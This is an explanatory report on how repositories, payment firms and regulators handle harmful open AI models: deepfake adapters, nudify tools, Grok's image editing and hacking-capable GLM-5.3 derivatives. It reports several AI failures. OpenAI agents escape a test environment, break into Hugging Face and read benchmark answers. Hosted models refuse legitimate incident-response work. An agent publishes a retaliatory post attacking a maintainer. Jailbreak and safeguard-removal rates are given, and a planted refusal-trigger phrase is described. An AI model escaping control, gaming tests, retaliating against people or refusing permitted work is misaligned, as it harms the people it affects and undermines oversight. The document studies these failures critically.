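Hugging Face already records file hashes, so it could probably have found every exact copy on its site with a simple search. Those copies stayed up because nobody with the power to remove them chose to. Converted and retrained versions are harder to find. Hugging Face can list derivatives because many uploaders name the model they started from, but someone who wants to avoid removal can leave that out. A list of hashes shared between repositories would also miss these versions.

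PhotoDNA avoids this problem for pictures because it uses a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. To do something similar for models, a repository would have to compare their weights or the pictures they produce.

### Why the dataset could be repaired

LAION reissued its list as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, the day after Runway withdrew the model. LAION could repair the list because each entry is separate. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had hashed the pictures in its list in 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare those hashes with the supplied ones without its staff having to open a link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford study had validated.

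Publishing the corrected list was dangerous because anyone could compare it with an old copy to see which links were missing. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, the comparison would have produced a directory of child abuse images. Thiel had worried about this and concluded that the list needed much more drastic changes. LAION therefore also removed other links, about 65 million from one version and 176 million from a stricter one, to hide the illegal links among them.

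LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. It does limit the number of links to images that LAION's partners already knew about. But LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized or re-saved copies, and no hash list includes uncatalogued images. Thiel's total of suspected instances was higher, at 3,226. Thiel also told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the study found, but described this as a "gut feeling".

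Releasing Re-LAION-5B did not change existing copies of LAION-5B. LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. They can use Re-LAION-5B to find the entries to remove, but LAION cannot remove the entries for them or check that they have done so. A future cleanup may be easier because researchers must now give their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B.

Nobody can clean the model in the same way. During training, each picture slightly adjusts many weights, so no separate part of the file holds what the model learned from it. A developer can only offer a replacement. Stability AI says it used filtered data for its own later versions, but people had to choose those over the old file.

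Many users did not upgrade from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face in August 2024, long after Stability AI had released its successors. A commenter in the 2022 discussion had predicted that restrictions on explicit images in later versions would lead fewer people to upgrade. Some users also stayed because the add-ons and derivatives they relied on were made for version 1.5.

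## Public pressure on Civitai and Hugging Face

In May 2025 the image-model repository Civitai banned every model made to imitate a real person. Civitai had lost its card payment processor, and potential replacements insisted on the ban, which no court or regulator had ordered. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

Runway could withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it had published the model. The models on Civitai came from thousands of uploaders, so critics targeted the site that hosted them. Reporters and researchers publicised what people were doing with the models, and payment companies did not want to be associated with it. Civitai depended on those companies for its income, so they could set terms without proof that the site had broken a law.

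### How people make the models, and how many there were

Most of the banned models were adapters, small files that alter an existing image generator such as Stable Diffusion. They are usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the generator's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights on pictures of one person. If one layer of the generator is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or a million in all, its adapter could be two thin grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold only 16,000 weights. Multiplying the two grids gives a full-sized grid of adjustments, which the software adds to the original layer. With the adapter loaded, the generator can put that person into any scene it can draw, including sexual ones.

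Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that 20 pictures can be enough to create a deepfake model of a person. According to one tutorial, this takes 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

To measure the scale, they collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which came to 34,439 models by about the end of 2024. An initial check suggested that nearly all of them produced photorealistic images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded the models 14,908,183 times since November 2022. (The paper's introduction rounds this up to more than 15 million.) One person can download many models, and one model can make any number of pictures, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people used the models or how many images they made.

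It is also hard to tell how many of the models were meant for sexual images. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 77 models had the tag "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, and 14 depicted performers in adult material. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

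Hawkins and colleagues then compared Civitai with Hugging Face. Using names and descriptions, they labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer generator, excluding variants with very few downloads. They found 2,083 that targeted identifiable people, 96% of them women. Only 197 of the 2,083 variants were on Hugging Face, so it was a minor host of such variants before the ban.

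Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached nearly the same total for Civitai using a different method. The site's records had a "person of interest" flag for models of real people, and 33,804 of 221,304 adapters had this flag in January 2025. Civitai could therefore have found most of these models at any time.

Civitai had little reason to check the models because its rules covered the pictures on the site but did not clearly forbid the models themselves. An uploader could stay within the rules by advertising a model with clothed example pictures. Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or picture they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 were for depictions of real people. Some of those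 requests were explicit despite the rules.

### How payment companies forced the ban

Press coverage had prompted limited changes at Civitai before. On the day 404 Media published an earlier investigation, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. The block applied only to the image generator on Civitai's own site, not to downloaded models.

Payment companies had more leverage. Civitai sold memberships and a currency called Buzz, which people spent on generating images or paid to other users. In the spring of 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money with content about real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

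These concessions were not enough. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai told users on Monday 19 May that card payments would stop that Friday. Civitai announced the ban on 22 May. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban a requirement "to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and gives the end of the week as the deadline. Civitai did not name the firms.

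The announcement also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images that President Trump had signed that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* names the outlet's own reporting as another cause. All of these probably contributed, but only the payment firms' condition explains why Civitai had to act within days.

The ban covered any depiction of a real person, sexual or not. Even fan art of Indiana Jones was banned if it looked like Harrison Ford. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors, though it called the change temporary.

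### What reappeared on Hugging Face

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but first left them available to their uploaders for "a short period of time". This was fair to people who had no other copy of their work, but it also let them move the models elsewhere. Other users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai said that payment companies were making it change its policies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found hundreds of members still working on the archive in July, some of them sharing software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

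The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People instead used a separate website that took a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 file hash and returned a link to the copy. Wagner and Cetinic had given 404 Media's reporter a spreadsheet listing all three for the deleted models, which the reporter used to find the 5,000 copies.

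That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The true share was probably higher, because the reporter could find only what the archivists had listed, and other copies may have been on other sites or personal computers.

Hugging Face could have used the hashes in the same spreadsheet to find every unaltered copy, whatever its name, but someone would still have had to decide which ones to remove. According to 404 Media, Hugging Face's policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people. But Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", and think that all such models probably broke it. Hugging Face had enforced a similar rule before, when a co-founder removed a singing AI model of China's president, Xi Jinping. The reasons given included a ban on impersonation without consent. Equivalent models of Joe Biden stayed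 up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

More than a week after the July report, the models were still on Hugging Face. Reporters from the news site Transformer then sent the company links to models they had found, including one for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed some of them but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the accounts that had uploaded the most models stayed open, with many similar models that the reporters had not listed.

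Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify such content, and asked people to report what they found. User reports are a poor way to find a file called "Test model", because the woman it depicts is unlikely to know it exists. Closing accounts might have done more, since Hawkins and colleagues had traced all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai to 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them.

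By June 2026, Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress and some or all of the other material from the accounts reported in 2025, but most of those accounts still existed. One user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics, including a former member of Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also reports that the site still had many adapters of famous entertainers.

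### The tools that run on Hugging Face's site

Running an adapter takes some know-how, but Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where anyone can try a model without installing anything. In an image-editing Space, a user uploads a photograph, types an instruction and gets an altered picture back. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied these tools for the European non-profit AI Forensics in *Unmoderated by Design*.

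On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generation. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, look for filters in the code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the user's instructions or pictures. The 3% refers to filters that the tools' own authors had written, so The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* is wrong to describe it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy.

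A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves refused such requests. The researchers therefore prompted each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to make a clothed woman topless, using an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven complied with a plain six-word request.

To learn what people asked for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or roughly 50 requests, targeted a minor. Of the people users tried to sexualise, 95% were women. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

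Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, since someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers kept no account details that would show this. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even if the true share were half as large, these would be common uses of the tools.

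Hugging Face can shut down a Space for everyone, which it cannot do with a downloaded model. On 30 July Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company what it had done about the findings. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site.

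Filtering every request may be impractical when outside developers write the code for each Space, but Hugging Face could still test the Spaces. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that tested Spaces automatically and found some that could make such images. The prototype does not show how often such a test would flag harmless tools, but Hugging Face could have people review the results before removing anything.

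Defenders of open source object that Hugging Face is infrastructure that neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose. They argue that blaming it would also mean blaming GitHub or any cloud company, so safeguards belong in the models and in the law. This is a reasonable argument against making a repository inspect each of its nearly three million models. It is weaker for the most popular Spaces, which are few enough to test and which Hugging Face's own rankings help people find.

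### Grok, where one company could change the service

People on Elon Musk's social network X can give instructions in public posts to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that users could have Grok edit pictures, including those posted by others. Within days, large numbers of people were asking it to undress women and girls, and the results appeared publicly on X.

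404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* puts the total at about three million sexualised images between the last week of December and the first week of January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She also cites reports that xAI's safety team for Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025.

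Authorities in several countries put pressure on X at once, as the timeline in Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026) shows. On 2 January, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures, and French prosecutors promised to investigate. Musk's first public response, the same day, was a laughing emoji. On 9 January, X limited image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to X on 11 January. The next day Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation.

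On 14 January, three weeks after the launch, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The German broadcaster DW reported that this applied to paying users too. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

Researchers could measure the effect on X. About half of the 20,000 Grok images that AI Forensics sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Some of the fall must have come before X's announcement, so the restriction to paying users or earlier unannounced changes may explain part of it.

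A day after the announcement, Bouchaud could still make photorealistic nudity on Grok's own website, including kinds that Grok refused to produce on X (Matthews, 2026). In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women on the site. xAI and X did not answer questions about the deepfakes but removed them soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that xAI had not shown that its changes worked, as AI Directory noted.

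The change was therefore partial, but for a different reason from Civitai's. xAI ran the website, the app and the account on X, and could have restricted all three. Once it did, users had no copy of Grok's image model to fall back on. Civitai's ban was stricter than X's, since it covered even innocent pictures, but Civitai could not control files that people had already downloaded. Neither company could remove images that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

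### What the pressure achieved

Civitai's ban made the models harder to find. Before the ban, someone could search for a celebrity by name on a site with 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Afterwards, they had to know about the archive, which held only some of the models. This probably reduced the audience, particularly among curious and unskilled users, but neither Hawkins et al. nor Wagner and Cetinic could measure the reduction because they collected their data too early.

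The ban also made it harder to get a model that the archive lacked. People could no longer download one from Civitai or pay someone there to make one, though they could still train their own from 20 pictures. The loss of income probably deterred few model makers. Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had earned about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500.

The actions of Civitai and its payment companies did not remove models that people had already downloaded to their computers. The pressure also had less effect on Hugging Face, which removed models when reporters sent it links but left similar ones in place. Hugging Face may have been less exposed because its business serves researchers and companies, whereas Civitai relied on individuals buying Buzz and memberships by card.

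### Who decides

Payment companies are not accountable to anyone outside the company for decisions like these, and they make them inconsistently. 404 Media reported that the payment company Stripe had served Civitai even though Stripe's own policy excluded adult content. When payment companies pressed Civitai, the resulting bans went well beyond abuse of real people, covering hypnosis and pictures of guns pointed at people. The bans later extended to all likenesses of real people, which would include a model for mocking Vladimir Putin. The people who lost access had no chance to contest the bans and did not know which firms had set the terms.

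Journalists are selective too, because they have limited time and famous victims make better stories. Transformer's two investigations were mostly about actresses and politicians, but only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded involved recognisable people. If Hugging Face mainly removes what reporters send it, most of the women targeted with these tools will get no help.

The usual argument for public pressure is that formal channels are slower. Ofcom was still gathering evidence for its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, nine months after opening it. On 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the European Commission's investigation. By contrast, X restricted Grok within three weeks, and Civitai banned its models within days of learning that it would lose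 card payments.

But public pressure was sometimes slow. Civitai's first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, two and a half years before the ban. Some governments also acted quickly, with Malaysia and Indonesia blocking X within three weeks of the feature's launch. X restricted Grok three days after those blocks and two days after Ofcom opened its case, so public anger alone may not have been enough. Ofcom's investigation also led X to fix a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography.

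Ofcom's slower process gives the company under investigation some protection. Ofcom has to publish provisional findings and let X respond before deciding. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies withdraw from a site, but the court has to find that this is proportionate and would prevent significant harm. The firms that set Civitai's terms did not have to meet either condition.

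## Open-weight models with hacking skills

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model that its uploader had advertised for hacking attacks. The model was an altered version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face left up another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, along with many similar models from other people. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed only that one and got no answer (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

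Models with hacking skills are harder to judge than the models of real people that Civitai banned. People have to find a program's flaws whether they want to repair it or break into it. Many companies pay testers to attack their systems, and those testers use much the same tools as criminals. A repository's staff can examine the file and the uploader's description, but they can't see what people do with the model after downloading it.

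### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When the company announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

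Anthropic tested the published model, GLM-5.3, and reported the results on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because of its hacking skills. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes the design and the scores. In the ExploitBench test, the model receives a known bug in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and has to write a complete exploit, a program that uses the bug to attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

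The other test had 100 tasks, each requiring the model to take full control of a piece of open-source software. GLM-5.3 completed 4% of them and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 completed none, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's staff also tried the model on more realistic work. One researcher had it examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainers. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Epoch AI built a similar page for Firefox with GLM-5.3.

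Other testers used ExploitBench too, with very different results:

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview, 14% |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 61.1% | Best US model, 100% |

Much of the spread in results comes from the scoring. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. CAISI gave Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a score of 32%. Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in joint tests by the US and British institutes, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks.

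GLM-5.3 looks nearly level with Mythos Preview on Anthropic's scoring, which is closer to what an attacker needs, but CAISI puts it about four months behind the best American models. Both can be true because Mythos Preview was already more than four months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Z.ai's figures, which Baptista and Chen report, also show GLM-5.3 well behind the newer Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, though slightly ahead at finding them.

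A real intrusion usually takes several steps after the first exploit. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once and never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although counting a single success is a generous standard.

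### How well its safeguards hold

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways of getting past these refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts at each variant. The model complied in 64% of attempts with the least effective and 100% with the most effective. Fasano and colleagues report that none of these methods worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

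The comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of Claude's training than it seems. Anthropic could try only the least effective of the three approaches on Claude, because the other two require more control than customers of a hosted model have. Claude resists those two because Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers.

Anthropic also removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3's weights, as Gade and colleagues had done with Llama 2. This cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Vonk reports that altered versions were online within days of the release, which was less time than the two weeks Z.ai had spent on the safeguards.

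Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that Anthropic does not mention Z.ai's claim that it spent the two-week delay on safety work, and that Anthropic sells a competing product. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The dispute is mostly about which safeguards count as "meaningful". Refusals may deter casual users even if they don't stop determined ones, but they cannot justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without them.

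### What counts as "designed for" an attack

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy therefore depends on a model's purpose, which a hosting platform has to infer from the uploader's description, the effect of any alterations to the model, or the model's abilities. These can suggest different purposes for the same file.

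The description is the easiest to check. The model that Hugging Face removed in October had its offensive purpose in its name. But an uploader can rename a model in a minute without changing its weights. The other altered version of GLM-5.3 from the same account has a more neutral name, and users must accept conditions before they can download it. The uploader says this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

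Hugging Face has not enforced the rule consistently, even against models that advertise an offensive purpose. On 11 November, Stokel-Walker reported that the site still carried a GLM-5.3 derivative whose description says it was built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claim to have tested it producing ransomware and keyloggers. The description alone is weak evidence of malicious intent, because "offensive security" is also the usual term for the legal business of testing clients' defences by attacking them. Working ransomware is much harder to explain as a service to clients, although some defenders build harmless imitations to test their systems.

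Removing a model's safeguards is weak evidence of a person's purpose. It affects the model's answers on every subject, and the person may want help with violent fiction or frank medical advice. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. That number shows how common the practice is, but it is a poor count of hacking tools because the labels don't indicate how well a model can hack.

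Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the altered versions got their skill from that training. If Hugging Face banned models based on their ability, it would have to remove the original along with the altered versions, and defenders would lose access to it too.

A workable rule would probably combine these kinds of evidence. Hugging Face could remove a model if its safeguards are gone and its uploader either offers it for attacks or shows it producing malware. It could then use file hashes to check whether the same uploader has posted identical weights under a milder name. It could also test the most popular altered models itself, much as AI Forensics did with image-editing Spaces, though a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may make that hardware easier to afford.

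As a possible compromise, Hugging Face could require proof of identity before anyone downloads an altered model with strong hacking skills, which would let professional testers keep using it. The access conditions on the altered GLM-5.3 are much weaker than this if users only have to click to accept them. People could still share the file elsewhere after downloading it, as they did with Civitai's models.

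Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but objects to a large public site distributing models with the safeguards already removed. How much it helps to take down these altered copies depends on the size of the model. Someone who can rent the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can probably also afford $1,200 to alter it, so taking down the copies mainly hinders people who have the money but lack the skill. A ready-made version of a small model that runs on a laptop could reach far more people, though a small model is likely to be worse at hacking. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn."

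### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself had needed a model that would handle attack code. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into its servers. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. They collected credentials there, used ordinary misconfigurations to reach the main database, and read the answers to the ExploitGym tasks.

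Hugging Face's security team had to work out what the agents had done from a record of more than 17,000 actions. It first sent the material to hosted models. In its disclosure, quoted by The Stack, Hugging Face says that "these requests were blocked by the providers' safety guardrails" because they contained large amounts of real attack code. The company complained that the models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to do the analysis.

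Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. But according to SC Media, Hugging Face's own triage system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 was used later. The Stack's quotations fit SC Media's account, since they mention GLM-5.2 only for the forensic work.

Fortune does not name the hosted model, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the refusals are a downside of Fable 5's cautious classifiers. A filter that examines one request at a time has little basis for telling an investigator from an attacker, because either could submit the same stolen password list or malicious command.

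In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it also revoked the affected credentials, tightened controls on its computing clusters, hired outside investigators and reported the incident to law enforcement. It changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the earlier system was slower. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

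Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a post on Hugging Face's blog, used the story to urge security teams to keep an open model ready. The advice is sound, although Hugging Face has an interest in giving it because its business is distributing open models. A provider could put trusted defenders on an allowlist, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but a company not already on the list may have to wait for approval during an attack. Even an approved company would have to send its logs, including any credentials in them, to an outside supplier.

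The break-in supports the case for Z.ai's original models more than the case for the altered ones. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and Hugging Face reported no difficulty getting it to read the logs. Hugging Face could therefore have removed every altered model from its site without losing the tool it used. If publishers make their safeguards stricter, a future open model might block investigators as the hosted ones did, and investigators would then have a good reason to want an altered copy.

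### Evidence of harm so far

If models like GLM-5.3 were causing widespread damage, a repository would have a stronger case for removing them despite their defensive uses. More than a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April.

Within weeks, researchers disclosed several serious flaws, including PHP2Shell, which affected PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert's main reason for calm is that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal using Epoch AI's Firefox attack would still have to get victims to visit a page containing it.

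The October disclosures are weak evidence against open weights. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and they reported the flaws so that PHP could fix them. But the lack of known cases of harm is also weak reassurance, since a victim may never learn which model wrote the attack code. Two months is a short time to look for harm, particularly if the most capable attackers are trying to hide.

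### Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data

Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. It released the model on 23 October and the weights on 4 November. Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33% on the same test.

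This kind of correction has an advantage over refusals. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can get that knowledge out. By 11 November, a week after the weights of Kimi K3.1 came out, Hugging Face was hosting an "unrestricted" version. Whoever made it may have removed the refusals, but that would not have restored what Moonshot left out of the training. Every copy and derivative starts from the filtered model, so nobody has to install an update.

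The effect was small, though. Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the filtering reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The filtered model still scored well over twice as high as its predecessor. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, since a model that understands how software works can often work out how to make it fail. Thiel made a similar point about Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to produce abuse images. Moonshot could have removed more of the skill by cutting ordinary programming material, but the model would then have been worse at the work most customers want.

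The filtering may also have made the model less useful to defenders. A single score does not separate the skills an attacker needs from those an investigator needs, and Hugging Face's team wanted a model that could recognise attack code. The change may not be permanent, because anyone who has the weights and collects the missing material can train the model on it, though that would take more work than removing refusals.

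A publisher also has to decide what data to filter out before it knows how people will misuse the model. If Moonshot learns next year that it left in something dangerous, filtering the data again will help only its next model. And attackers who find Kimi too limited can use GLM-5.3 instead.

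## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib who had rejected its code. Filtering a model's training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would not have prevented this, because any model that can write blog posts can also write angry ones. Only the agent's operator could switch it off, and nobody else knew who the operator was.

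### From the rejected change to the shutdown

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a tool for drawing graphs in the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a "pull request" on GitHub, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI. In response, the project had begun to require that a human who understands the change take part in every contribution.

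MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through its user's computer and online accounts with little supervision. On 10 February it opened a pull request that it said would make one operation about 36% faster, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. The task was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up for new programmers to learn on than he would have needed to make the change himself. He saw from the website linked to the account that an AI agent was using it, and closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

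The agent replied with a link to a new post on its blog. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and a fear that AI would make him redundant. To support this, the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. A second post called the dispute "Two Hours of War".

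A reader named Robert Lehmann explained to Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub's public record. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, so the request, the rejection and the retaliation all happened in one night. The agent also posted an apology during this period, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, estimates from the agent's website that the agent had been running for less than four days when it published the attack.

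Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, calling the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. By the time Shambaugh wrote about the statement, the agent's GitHub account was no longer active. He had asked the operator to shut the agent down, and in an interview on 9 March, he and his interviewer both spoke as if this had been done.

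### What each party could do

OpenClaw's developers, the publisher in this case, could not remotely stop a copy running on someone else's computer. Shambaugh estimated that the software was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Changing the default settings in the next version would not have affected this operator's agent, which no longer used the defaults. If a repository had stopped offering OpenClaw for download, agents already running would have been unaffected, just as Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion did not affect saved copies. The agent posted through GitHub's ordinary command-line tool, using accounts the operator had given it, so it did not need to exploit any of OpenClaw's security flaws.

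The companies that supplied the models had more control. The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no company saw everything the agent did. Still, the provider whose model wrote the attack had received a request about a named person and returned the text. If it kept records, it could probably have found the account by searching them for a sentence from the post. But outsiders did not know which provider to ask, and the operator already had other providers to switch to.

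It is less clear that a provider could have blocked the post before it went out. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites. But at least one model wrote it for MJ Rathbun, if the operator's account is true. A filter that blocked all angry criticism of named individuals would also block a fair complaint about a landlord.

Some members of the public tried to interfere with the agent. Two readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. The phrase might have interrupted the agent if it was running on Claude when it read one of those pages. It may also have hindered Shambaugh, who found that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the case. He blamed their safety filters, while the readers thought the test phrase was the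 more likely cause, at least for Claude. Hugging Face's investigators had similar trouble with hosted models that July.

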